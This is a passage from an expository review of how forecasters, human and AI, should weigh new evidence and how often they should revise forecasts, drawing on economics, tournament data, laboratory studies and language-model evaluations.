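To estimate $D$, an agent's designers can take the average squared gap between old and new forecasts on many past questions and subtract $v_0 + v_1$. If the average squared gap is 0.020 and both spreads are 9.4 points, $D$ is about 0.0023, which corresponds to a typical move of 5 points. They shouldn't use the gap on the current question instead, since a large gap may be mostly noise.

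They also need separate estimates for different kinds of days. If one day in a hundred brings a 40-point move and the others bring nothing, the average $D$ is 0.0016 and the weight for two single runs is 0.54. An agent that applied this weight every day would discard nearly half of the 40-point revision. The agent should therefore choose the weight after seeing what sort of evidence has arrived, using a weight near 1 after a committee vote, for example.

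### When the errors are not independent

Two forecasts from one model probably share some errors. For example, every run might misread the question's resolution criteria in the same way. If $r$ is the covariance of the two errors, the best weight becomes

$$w = \frac{D+v_0-r}{D+v_0+v_1-2r}$$

An error that is identical in both forecasts adds the same amount to $v_0$, $v_1$ and $r$, so it cancels. The formula then depends only on the noise that differs between runs, which repeated runs measure. But blending cannot remove the shared error, so the combined forecast will be less accurate than the formula implies.

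The weighting formula is meant for forecasts made without seeing the old number, so a more serious failure occurs when the agent has already seen it. Suppose the old forecast in the file is 56%, the evidence warrants 80%, and the agent answers 68% because it has the file in view, which already gives the old forecast half the weight. If the harness then averages 56% and 68%, the published forecast is 62%, a quarter of the way from 56% to 80%.

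The formula also goes wrong if today's runs all miss evidence that the old forecast used, such as when they find the bill's postponement but not the committee vote. The runs agree, so $v_1$ looks small and the formula gives them nearly all the weight. Changing the weights won't reliably fix this, because the agent needs the evidence behind the old forecast.

### Looking at fixed intervals

Economists have studied the same problem for firms that must pay to find out whether their prices are still right. *Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2006) shows that a producer facing such costs rationally ignores the news between occasional updates. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) gives a simple formula for the interval between updates.

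In forecasting terms, let $m$ be the expected squared change in the correct forecast per day. Just after a review the published number is right, and $\tau$ days later its expected squared error is $m\tau$, for an average of $m\tau/2$ over the interval. Reviewing every $\tau$ days therefore costs $c/\tau + S m \tau/2$ a day, which is lowest at

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{S\,m}}$$

With the earlier figures (\$4 a forecast, \$20 a day per unit of Brier score and $m = 0.005$), the agent should forecast about every nine days. If the research cost four times as much, the interval would only double.

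A fixed clock suits questions on which small pieces of news arrive steadily, such as the level of a share price. The formula assumes a constant $m$, so an agent has to recompute the interval as the forecast approaches 0% or 100% or as the deadline nears. A fixed clock also delays the response to sudden events. With a nine-day interval, the agent reads an important report four and a half days after it appears, on average.

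### Reacting to evidence

Forecasting when new evidence appears avoids that delay. *Forecast-Dojo*, a replay environment built from prediction-market questions and dated news, offers a measure of how much the timing matters. For agents without notes, the average Brier score fell by 0.071 between consecutive forecasts in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence, and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. (These are Brier's original scores, summed over all the answers.)

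The tenfold difference supports saving research for days with news, but an agent could not have used the same measure to decide when to do that research. Ye and colleagues counted the dated evidence that other models had recorded in their notes, which is known only after the research is done. To choose forecast dates, they used signals that are easier to observe. They gave a question with $n$ usable days about $\sqrt{n}$ forecasts, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. They then divided the question's duration into that many periods and picked a date from each, favouring days with large market movements and heavy news coverage. A working agent can watch the same signals, although it cannot know whether a later day in the period will bring bigger news.

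The agent can use a cheap check to decide whether to do full research. Suppose the next scheduled forecast is ten days away and one day in ten brings news that typically moves the estimate by 20 points. Acting on such news is worth 20 × 10 × 0.04 = \$8. Full research today has an expected gain of 80 cents and costs \$4, so it isn't worth doing. Now suppose a small model can scan the headlines for 5 cents, catches 90% of important news, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other days. The agent would then do full research on 13.5% of days, with an expected cost of 59 cents, including the scan, and an expected gain of 72 cents.

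The margin is small and depends on the scan catching most of what matters. The scan also tends to miss the same things every day, such as a ruling that only the local press covered. Occasional full forecasts on a fixed schedule limit how long these misses can last.

Known dates are easier to handle. If the committee will vote on 12 May, a forecast made on 11 May will be out of date the next day, so the agent should wait until 13 May unless somebody has to act before the vote. The agent should check more often shortly before a deadline if much of the information arrives then, as it does in a basketball game or an election count. If an event is equally likely on any day, the agent has no reason to do more research in the last week than in earlier weeks, but it should still lower its forecast as time runs out without the event.

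### Why silence can require an update

An agent that forecasts only when it finds news will leave many forecasts too high. Keeping the volcano forecast at its starting 40% would add about 0.03 to the expected Brier score after 50 quiet days, and 0.12 after 90.

Correcting this needs no research. When the agent makes its first forecast, it can also record how the probability should change if nothing happens, and the harness can apply that schedule automatically every day. The probability should fall for a question on whether a volcano will erupt by a given date, rise for one on whether a prime minister will stay in office until December, and stay the same for one on a vote with a fixed date.

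The forecast should also fall more slowly if the agent could have missed the event. If its monitoring would miss one eruption in five, the forecast after 50 days without a report should be 27% instead of 23%, because the volcano may already have erupted. An agent whose search tool returned an error has learned nothing from the lack of reports and should keep its forecast unchanged until the tool works.

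### When changing the number is itself costly

So far, the only cost has been that of looking. A firm that changes its prices also has to print new lists and explain itself to customers, and Alvarez and colleagues add a fixed cost for each change. Their firm then looks, and changes its price only if the gap between the current price and the right one is wide enough. If looking is free and a change costs $a$, the firm should tolerate gaps of up to about

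$$\left(\frac{6\,m\,a}{S}\right)^{1/4}$$

With the figures above, a cost of \$1 per revision would justify ignoring gaps of up to 20 points, and a cost of 10 cents would justify ignoring gaps of up to 11 points. Small costs have this large effect because the loss from a small gap is proportional to its square.

When reviewing is costly too, the time to the next review depends on the gap the firm has just found. If the longest interval is $\hat\tau$, a firm that leaves a gap $g$ uncorrected should review again after $\hat\tau - g^2/m$ days. With a maximum of ten days and $m = 0.005$, the firm should wait 8 days after finding a 10-point gap and 5.5 days after finding a 15-point gap. It reviews sooner when the gap is wider because the gap may soon be too wide to tolerate.

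Surveys are consistent with this. Alvarez and colleagues report that the median firm in the euro area reviews its prices 2.7 times a year and changes them once, though they warn that coarse answer categories make both figures imprecise. An agent can do the same by updating a working estimate at every review and changing its published forecast only when the gap between the two is large. The next update should start from the working estimate. If nobody has made plans based on the published forecast, the agent has no reason to delay changing it.

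Operations researchers use demand forecasts to plan orders and staffing, and they also study the cost of revising those forecasts. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) simulated a supplier who orders perishable goods in three stages and pays more for late additions and cancellations. They compared two forecasters that were equally accurate at every stage. One approached the truth steadily from above or below, while the other jumped between too high and too low. The supplier's average profit was 0.8% to 1.2% higher with the steady forecaster when margins were high, and 2.1% to 3.5% higher when they were low. The advantage disappeared if the supplier waited and ordered only once, but waiting reduced profits with either forecaster.

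Neither forecaster is coherent. The steady one underreacts, so its second revision moves in the same direction as its first, and the jumpy one overreacts. The simulation shows that a forecaster who overreacts can be worse for a planner than an equally accurate one who underreacts, but it doesn't show that good forecasters should smooth their forecasts.

Many forecasters smooth their forecasts anyway. Van Belle and colleagues quote the economist William Nordhaus, who in 1987 described a forecaster who smoothed his numbers because accurate but jumpy ones would drive his customers crazy. *On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) studied the simplest way to smooth, a weighted average of the old and new forecasts for the same date, on four public datasets with several forecasting models. On some datasets the averages were steadier and more accurate than the original forecasts,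 and on the others they were much steadier but slightly less accurate.

Both results follow from the weighting formula. Averaging improves accuracy until the old estimate has its best weight, and giving it more weight than that makes the forecasts steadier but less accurate. Using a weight $w'$ instead of the best weight $w$ raises the expected Brier score by $(w'-w)^2(D+v_0+v_1)$. For a typical move of 20 points and two runs that each have a spread of 9.4 points, using an equal average instead of the best weight of 0.85 adds 0.007.

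The choice of which old forecast to average also matters. Godahewa and colleagues distinguish partial interpolation, which uses the previous raw forecast, from full interpolation, which uses the previous smoothed one. Suppose news justifies a lasting 20-point rise and the weights are equal. Partial interpolation moves the published number by 10 points at the first revision and by the remaining 10 at the second. Full interpolation moves it by a total of 10 points after the first revision, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, getting closer to 20 without reaching it.

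### Foster and Stine's filter

A fixed average slows every revision, including those that later forecasts confirm. Foster and Stine propose a filter that uses many past series to learn how much of each revision tends to last. It treats every forecast as a weighted sum of the pieces of information that had arrived by then:

$$\hat Y_t = r_{t1}Q_1 + r_{t2}Q_2 + \dots + r_{tt}Q_t$$

Here $Q_s$ is the new information at step $s$, scaled so that the pieces are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and $r_{ts}$ is the weight that the forecast at step $t$ gives it. In a coherent series, a piece of information keeps the same weight from the moment it arrives, whereas in a volatile series its weight starts large and later shrinks. The filter replaces the weights on $Q_s$ with their average from step $s$ to the end, then adds up the reweighted pieces.

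Suppose a forecaster at 50% hears good news, jumps to 80% on Monday and falls back to 60% on Tuesday without any new information. If the forecaster always reacts to good and bad news of this kind in the same way, the filter gives 70% on both days. This reduces the total squared error, measured against the forecast the news justified, by 0.02, whether that forecast was 60%, 70% or 80%. Replacing two different numbers with their average always reduces their total squared distance from a fixed target. Foster and Stine use the same fact to prove that the filter never raises total expected squared error.

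Foster and Stine tested the filter on forecasts of the winner in 1,161 professional basketball games, updated every 15 seconds from the score. Every series began at 50%, so total movement should have averaged 0.25. The filter reduced the average from 0.377 to 0.253, which removed almost all of the excess movement. Accuracy barely changed, with average squared error falling from 0.1598 to 0.1589. Foster and Stine have no proof that the filter always reduces movement, and some filtered forecasts fell outside the range from 0% to 100%.

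The guarantee covers the total error over a series, so individual forecasts can get worse. If the forecaster had moved too slowly, to 60% on Monday and then to the correct 80% on Tuesday, the filter would again give 70% on both days, making Tuesday's forecast worse. The filter also needs many series with a common timetable. Basketball games have one, but an agent's questions open at different times, last from days to months and receive news on no fixed schedule. The agent's designers would therefore first have to group questions whose information arrives in a similar way.

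## Evidence from people: tournaments, markets and laboratory studies

People revise forecasts by judgement, without formulas for how often to revisit a question or how much to change the forecast. The largest record of these revisions comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed over 400,000 probability forecasts from four years of the tournament, covering almost 500 questions about world politics. The forecasters were volunteers for the Good Judgment Project, the winning team.

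### What accurate forecasters did

The main sample is 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The median question stayed open for 81 days, and people could change their forecasts whenever they liked.

Atanasov and colleagues describe each person's updating habits with three measures. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that Syria's president will lose office by a certain date, later re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Her update frequency is 3, counting the first forecast and the two changes. Her update magnitude is 28 points, the average of her 20-point and 36-point changes. Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeats the number before it. Leaving a forecast alone does not count as confirming it. The average person made two forecasts per question, moved 20 points at a time, and had a confirmation rate of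 19%.

A forecaster who starts out badly wrong on a question can end up with both a large revision and a bad score on it. The researchers therefore measured habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, and repeated this with 50 different splits. The table gives the Brier scores their model predicts for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each habit, with the other habits held at their averages. The scores are on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2, and the average is 0.36.

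| Habit | Low value | Predicted score | High value | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average move | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries restating the old number | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

People who combined both habits, making small, frequent changes, scored 0.292 on average, while people who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.432. Most of the 0.140 gap came from discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Better calibration accounted for only 0.021 of it.

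The result for restating is the weakest of the three. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Someone who checks the news and correctly finds no reason to change their forecast will also restate the old number, so the finding doesn't justify making an agent change its forecast every time it checks.

### Skill, effort and a good first forecast

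Skilled forecasters may take smaller steps because they start close to the right answer and have little to correct, so this evidence doesn't show that smaller steps improve accuracy. The data fit this explanation well. People who moved in small steps made much better first forecasts than others, but their advantage had shrunk by almost two thirds by the last forecast. Frequent updaters, by contrast, started out no better than anyone else and improved over time.

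Some of this pattern would appear even among perfectly coherent forecasters. Someone who can justifiably start at 10% should expect to move less afterwards than someone who starts at 50%, and making more updates divides that movement into smaller steps.

Atanasov and colleagues tried to separate the updating habits from general ability. When they controlled for psychological test scores, the link between step size and accuracy stayed about as strong, while the link between update frequency and accuracy weakened by a quarter. Controlling for each person's accuracy on the other half of the questions removed about three quarters of the first link and half of the second. This may mean that small steps are mostly a sign of skill, but the result is hard to interpret because, if small steps do improve accuracy, people's scores on the other questions already include the benefit.

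Effort probably explains some of the frequent updaters' success, since they logged in more often and clicked on more news links. But people who made small updates logged in less often than others and clicked on no more news links, while those who often restated their forecasts logged in more and did worse. Atanasov and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy does not come from hard work alone. However, they left effort out of their models for predicting accuracy because they had no record of effort on individual questions and had news clicks for only two of the four seasons.

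They also simulated what would have happened if people had changed their forecasts by more or less at each update. With steps 30% larger, the forecaster in the Syrian example would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to 4%. With steps 30% smaller, she would have gone to 39% and then to 14%. Because the steps add up, the simulated last forecast is the first forecast plus 1.3 or 0.7 times the total change, unless it hits 0% or 100% on the way. The simulation therefore tests whether people ended up too close to their first forecast, as they would if they were anchored on it.

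The forecasters updated too little, but only slightly. Making every update 20% to 30% larger improved the average score of their last forecasts by 0.3%, and making updates smaller worsened it by up to 4%. The median forecaster would have done best with updates 10% larger.

Excess movement, however, suggests overreaction among people who took large steps. It averaged 0.074 for people whose typical step was above the median of 19 points and 0.006 for those below it. The two results are compatible because a bad first forecast also creates excess movement. Someone who opens at 5% when the evidence warrants 20%, and never updates, has an expected excess of 0.135 once the outcome is known, without having reacted to any news. The people who took large steps had worse first forecasts, so some of their excess probably came from correcting them.

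### What carrying forecasts forward rewards

The tournament scored people daily. If someone did not update, their forecast from the day before stood, and their score for a question was the average of their daily scores. The organisers wanted people to update whenever they could improve a forecast, and explained the rule to them.

Suppose two people with identical judgement both forecast 50% at the start of a 90-day question. On day 30, news arrives that warrants 70% or 30%. One person updates immediately and the other never does. On the tournament's scale, the second person's expected score is 0.08 worse each day for the remaining 60 days, which makes their average for the question 0.053 worse. The predicted difference between making 1.1 and 2.8 forecasts per question was 0.06, so stale forecasts could account for most of it.

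Whether that is a flaw depends on what the score is for. A stale forecast harms anyone who consults it. But a manager deciding which of the two people to ask for a new forecast should have no preference, and the scores would wrongly suggest that one is better.

Atanasov and colleagues have some evidence that frequent updaters were more accurate for reasons beyond having more recent forecasts. Their individual forecasts still scored about 0.08 standard deviations better after adjusting for how late in the question each one was made. However, people chose when to forecast, and frequent updaters may have done so just after informative news.

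The passage of time could also have helped them. On 73% of the questions the researchers could classify, the deadline mattered and the status quo held, so anyone who kept lowering the probability of change as the deadline approached would have become more accurate. On the remaining questions, the link between frequency and accuracy was nearly as strong. The link between step size and accuracy was two thirds weaker and no longer statistically significant, although only 165 people answered enough of those questions to be included.

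Extra updates may bring diminishing returns. Each season, the project named its top 2% superforecasters and put them in teams, where they made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time. Among 175 of them, smaller steps were still associated with better scores, but the association between frequency and scores was a third weaker and could have been due to chance. Since the ordinary forecaster made only two forecasts per question, the tournament provides little evidence about whether an agent should move from weekly to daily forecasts. An agent's designers also choose its schedule, so how often it updates doesn't indicate its skill.

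### An hour of training

At the start of each season, the organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to roughly an hour of training. It taught them to find base rates from comparable cases, combine conflicting sources and update on new information, but it did not recommend updating in small steps. The training improved accuracy by about 8% to 10% in every season.

In the main sample, trained people changed their forecasts by an average of 19 points per update, compared with 22 for untrained people. They also made 2.2 forecasts per question instead of 1.9, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps accounted for 29% of the effect of training on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. They estimate that more frequent updates accounted for 17%, with an interval that includes zero.

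Random assignment to training makes it credible that training improved accuracy and led people to make smaller updates. It does not show that smaller updates improved accuracy, because update size was not randomly assigned. Learning to use base rates could have improved people's first forecasts, which would have made them more accurate overall and left them with less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues suggest this explanation and warn that telling forecasters to make small updates would probably not help. The sample also includes only people who updated on at least ten questions, and training may have affected who qualified.

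### Conservatism and anchoring

In the tournament, nobody could know the right forecast on any given day. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter can calculate it.

In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards gave a well-known example of what he called conservatism, in which people revise their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. One bag contains 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Every red chip multiplies the odds that this is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and every blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the final odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The correct probability is therefore 97%, but people typically answered between 70% and 80%.

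Tversky and Kahneman, whose wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of an unrelated percentage, gave a similar explanation of anchoring, that people start from a number and adjust it too little. In another of their experiments, participants produced the starting number themselves. One group of students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group had the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from the result.

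Both faults leave people too close to where they started, but the remedies differ. In Edwards's task, people gave the chips too little weight, which they could have done without writing down an earlier estimate. In the multiplication task, the partial result affected the answer. Hiding an old forecast can prevent anchoring on it, but it won't correct a forecaster's tendency to give strong evidence too little weight.

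### Weak and strong evidence

Later experiments mostly confirmed conservatism, but they mainly tested strong evidence. A 2019 survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin covers over 500 experimental treatments, from 21 papers, in which people use signals to judge which of two possibilities is true, and the signals are equally reliable whichever is true. Augenblick and colleagues found that none of these treatments used a signal with less than a 60% chance of being correct.

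They therefore ran an experiment with much weaker signals. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability, and 500 online participants saw one card from the chosen deck. If 55% of the green deck's cards were diamonds and 55% of the purple deck's were spades, a diamond made the green deck 55% likely. They varied this percentage, the card's precision, from just above 50% to about 95%. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a $100 bonus.

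Participants overreacted to cards with a precision below 60% and underreacted to those above 67%, switching at about 64%. If $s$ is the absolute log likelihood ratio of the card, people answered on average as if it were

$$\hat s = 0.88\, s^{0.76}$$

An exponent below 1 means that perceived strength grows more slowly than true strength. The table shows what the formula predicts.

| Correct probability | Predicted answer | Weight given to the card, where 1 is correct |
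|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.2 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

Augenblick and colleagues think that people usually know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat weak news as stronger than it is and strong news as weaker. In support of this, participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions, as did those whose answers varied less, and the errors shrank over twelve rounds. A simple dislike of answering "50%" does not explain the results, since 69 of the 72 people who saw a completely uninformative card gave exactly that answer.

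The errors on weak cards are small in percentage points, but they can accumulate. Ten independent reports pointing the same way, each with a precision of 55%, should take a forecaster from 50% to 88%. If she overweights each one as the formula predicts, she reaches 93%. A single report as strong as all ten together would take her only to 82%. She would therefore overreact to evidence that arrived gradually and underreact to equally strong evidence that arrived all at once.

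This assumes that she weighs each report separately. When participants saw three cards at once, they gave the three less weight than a single card carrying the same information. Overweighting weak evidence may therefore matter more for a forecaster who updates after every minor article than for one who reads a week's articles together.

The same misjudgement affected how much information people bought. In another part of the experiment, participants could pay 50 cents for one card, \$1.50 for two or \$3 for three. At a precision of 55%, even one card was worth less than its price, but most people bought at least one. At 73%, buying all three was worthwhile, but 81% of people bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases, and reluctance to choose the highest option may explain some of the missed ones. A forecaster who made both mistakes would do too much research when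 the available evidence was weak and too little when it was strong.

Drawing cards from a deck is unlike following the news, so in the published version of the study Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at successive moments in hypothetical games. They compared the answers with an independent statistical estimate. Fans changed their estimates too much after a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence of the result, and too little after one in the fourth. Another card experiment with starting probabilities of 25%, 33% and 50% produced the same pattern as the first.

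The type of question seems to matter as well as strength. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that surveys of economic and financial forecasters mostly find overreaction, while experiments on inferring a hidden state mostly find underreaction. The type of question may explain part of this difference. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), people given both tasks in the same setting underreacted when judging the underlying state and overreacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. A forecaster might therefore be too slow to conclude that a company is well run but too quick to raise her estimate of its next profit.

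Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) focus on limits to people's attention and information processing. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, they point out that people typically underreact in laboratory tasks, which are simple, and more often overreact in financial markets, which are complex. A forecasting question about a bill or an election is usually closer in complexity to a financial market, so the card experiment's 64% switching point is unlikely to apply to it.

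### Betting and options markets

Traders have more money at stake and more experience than participants in an online experiment. Augenblick and colleagues studied over five million price observations across five sports from Betfair, a betting exchange, and 23 years of options on the S&P 500, whose prices imply probabilities for the share index's future level. They could not observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left before the match ended or the option expired as a substitute, since a goal or a day's trading usually reveals more about the result when little time remains.

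In every market, prices moved too much early on, when there was little to learn, and later moved too little for the uncertainty that was resolved. Coherent forecasts would give a slope of 1 when movement is regressed on the fall in uncertainty. The slopes for sports ranged from 0.81 for basketball to 0.95 for hockey, and the slope for options was 0.73 after an adjustment for risk. The sports results imply that overreaction gives way to underreaction when the news typically justifies a single move of about 12 points. In the options data, the switch came about ten trading days before expiry.

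Market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and how they trade with each other, so the results do not show how any individual updates. Random errors in prices could explain some of the excess early movement. The researchers limited such errors in the sports data by keeping at most one price a minute and dropping moments with little trading. But random errors cannot explain why prices moved too little near the end, because they can only add to expected movement.

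### Small steps and decisive news

Good forecasters usually made small updates in the tournament, where most of the news was undramatic and many events developed gradually. Atanasov and colleagues caution that this pattern may not hold in sports or clinical trials, where a single result can greatly change the probabilities.

An average can also hide rare large moves. Nine revisions of 2 points and one of 92 average 11 points, the same as the superforecasters' average. Suppose a forecaster gives a prime minister a 10% chance of leaving office by December, and in October the prime minister announces that she will step down within a month. If the right forecast is now 97% but the forecaster refuses to move more than 11 points at a time, the new forecast would be 21%. The forecaster's expected score on the one-probability Brier scale would be 0.61, compared with 0.03 for a forecast of 97%.

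Small adjustments can also do harm when there is little reason to make them. In a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues, experts adjusted statistical forecasts for supply chains. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, while larger ones improved them. Atanasov and colleagues contrast this with their own results and suggest as one explanation that the experts made small changes to show they were paying attention.

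A forecaster who wants to correct the errors in the card experiment should therefore update less than she is inclined to after a minor article and more after a decisive announcement. Shrinking every update by the same fraction would reduce her overreaction to the article but worsen her underreaction to the announcement.

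## Controlled tests: how language models react to new evidence

The people in the card experiments misjudged evidence even though they knew how reliable each card was. Language models handle that kind of task well. In the urn problems in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models received the contents of the urns, the starting odds and the chips drawn, and nine of ten model configurations combined this evidence correctly to within rounding. News is harder because articles don't come with likelihood ratios, so a model that multiplies odds perfectly can still give a committee vote the wrong weight.

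Suppose an agent previously forecast 56% for the bill and now answers 50% when the evidence warrants 39%. It may have given the postponement too little weight, stayed too close to 56% because that was its own forecast, or deferred to a number in its prompt regardless of who wrote it. An experimenter has to control what the model sees to tell these faults apart.

### Headlines and the Metaculus crowd

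*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a test that compares changes in a model's forecasts with changes in the combined forecast on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast public events. The researchers used yes/no questions with at least 100 individual forecasts and treated each new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened. They then searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the title and headline of the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs of questions and news items.

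Each model answered a question twice, rating the event's likelihood from 1 to 10. The first prompt gave the date the question opened and no news. The second gave a news article's date and headline. The second prompt did not include the model's first answer, so these results cannot reflect anchoring on an earlier forecast.

The six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Three were DeepSeek-R1 models trained to reason before answering, and the other three were their ordinary counterparts. The researchers labelled each update by the model and by the crowd as up, down or unchanged, and counted how often the two labels matched.

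| Model family and size | Ordinary model, latest headline | Reasoning model, latest headline | Reasoning model, all headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22% | 34% | 30% |

Random guessing would give 33% agreement, so even the best result is barely better than chance. The researchers also estimated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the words in their answers, but this did no better.

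Agreement rose to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter one when they only had to choose whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast. Subtracting one rough probability from another evidently hides some of a model's ability to judge direction. But both models also tended to answer "still" (no change), which counted as agreement whenever the crowd had not moved, so the gain may overstate how well they understood the news.

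Giving the larger reasoning models every headline since the question opened made them agree with the crowd less often. The 8-billion model's agreement on the direction-only question fell from 49% to 44%. On the same question, the 7-billion model wrongly answered "up" 278 times when the crowd's forecast had not changed, versus 221 when it saw only the latest headline. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models give old and new headlines equal weight or get distracted by longer prompts. The models may also count some events more than once, since several comments can lead to articles about the same event.

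### Did these models underreact?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models moved far too little. However, their main measure of update size is the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which ignores the direction of the error. If the crowd rises by 10 points, a model that falls by 5 scores the same as one that rises by 25. The typical difference was about 15 or 16 points, which could come from moves that were too small, too large or in the wrong direction. The models also often moved when the crowd did not, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to move too little.

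The comparison can penalize a correct response. EvolveCast measures the crowd's change from the day the question opened to the day of the article, but its main test gives the model only the latest headline. In the bill example, a well-informed crowd goes from 30% to 56% after the committee vote and then to 39% after the postponement, an overall rise of 9 points. A model that sees only the postponement should drop from 30% to 18%. EvolveCast would count that as wrong in both direction and size. The version with all the headlines should fix this problem, but it didn't help, which suggests that the models had other difficulties too.

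The answer scale adds more errors. A crowd that moves from 42% to 45% counts as "up", but a model restricted to ten ratings will usually give the same rating twice. The researchers also adjusted the crowd's probabilities, but not the models' ratings, with a formula that turns 60% into 57% and 90% into 70%. A crowd move from 60% to 90% therefore counts as 13.5 points, so a model that made the same move would appear to overshoot by 16.5 points. At lower probabilities, a model that matches the crowd's move can appear to underreact slightly. The formula turns 10% into 9% and 30% into 32%, so a 20-point crowd move counts as about 23 points.

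Some models' training data may also have included the news. The questions all date from after October 2023, but the developers have not disclosed when the training data end. If the data covered an event, a model's first answer may already have reflected it, leaving less reason for the answer to change later. The researchers compare each model with itself, but this does not remove the problem.

The crowd is also an imperfect standard, since people may comment when there is no news or respond to an article the search missed. EvolveCast shows that small models respond erratically to headlines, but not that they underreact. Most forecasting agents now use much larger models, which may not respond erratically.

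### Reasoning without any news

A study by He and colleagues examined how a model's estimate changes as it reasons without new information. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on three tasks: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers told the models to question their existing opinion in some prompts and to argue only for it in others, and gave no such instruction in the rest.

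A coherent forecaster would score zero on the slope test, but scores were positive in 51 of the 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. If a slope of 0.037 held for five steps, an estimate that began 20 points above the average would end 24 points above it. With a slope of 0.103, it would end 33 points above.

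He et al. conclude that models entrench their prior views. Telling models to question their opinions hardly changed the average slope. Debate did better in forecasting, where none of the 18 slopes differed reliably from zero and 12 were negative. All three negative slopes for step-by-step reasoning came from the conference task, under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing opinion. That prompt should have produced the most entrenchment, so the slope does not simply measure how firmly a model holds its view.

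The method of measuring beliefs may also have affected the slopes. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step. It was told to give its own assessment as an outside observer, so the probabilities partly reflect how persuasive it found the argument. It was supposed to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones, but it had also been given the later steps.

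If a coming change influences an earlier rating, the slope is positive even for a coherent forecaster. For example, if the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the true changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a quarter of each change leaks into the rating before it, the slope would be about 0.03. Ratings from other models and from two people had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with GPT-4o's, but they followed the same procedure, so this agreement does not rule out leakage.

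Forecasting setups with steeper slopes tended to have worse Brier scores, and those with a slope of about 0.04 did worse than always answering 50%. He et al. describe the relationship as causal, but the setups used different models, prompts and reasoning methods, so something else about a weak model could explain both the steeper slope and the worse score. Across all their data, reasoning moved estimates slightly closer to the truth on average.

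These results don't show that models ignore news, because He and colleagues tested only internal reasoning and left the response to outside evidence for future work.

### Experiments with new results in every round

Akke and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 responded to repeated new evidence on problems from biochemistry and materials science, such as finding the best combination of ligand, base, solvent and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed a few experiments and received the results from an existing dataset. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from the model's reasoning, its confidence that each component belonged to the best combination.

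Here the same tests gave the opposite result. In 1,350 runs, the slopes were negative and excess movement was positive at every step, both signs of overreaction. The first results changed the models' estimates about three times as much as later ones did. The pattern was the same whether the prompt used real chemical names, gave only chemical properties or replaced everything with unrelated labels such as cars and trees, so prior knowledge of chemistry does not seem to have caused or prevented the overreaction.

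Some of this may be measurement noise, which made even a simulated ideal Bayesian appear to overreact on both uncorrected tests. Without an estimate of the noise, a small negative slope or a small amount of excess movement is therefore no evidence of overreaction. The simulated Bayesian's false slope of −0.035 was almost as large in magnitude as the average slope of +0.037 that He and colleagues found in forecasting. If the ratings in their study were equally noisy relative to the spread of estimates, its true average slope would be about +0.07.

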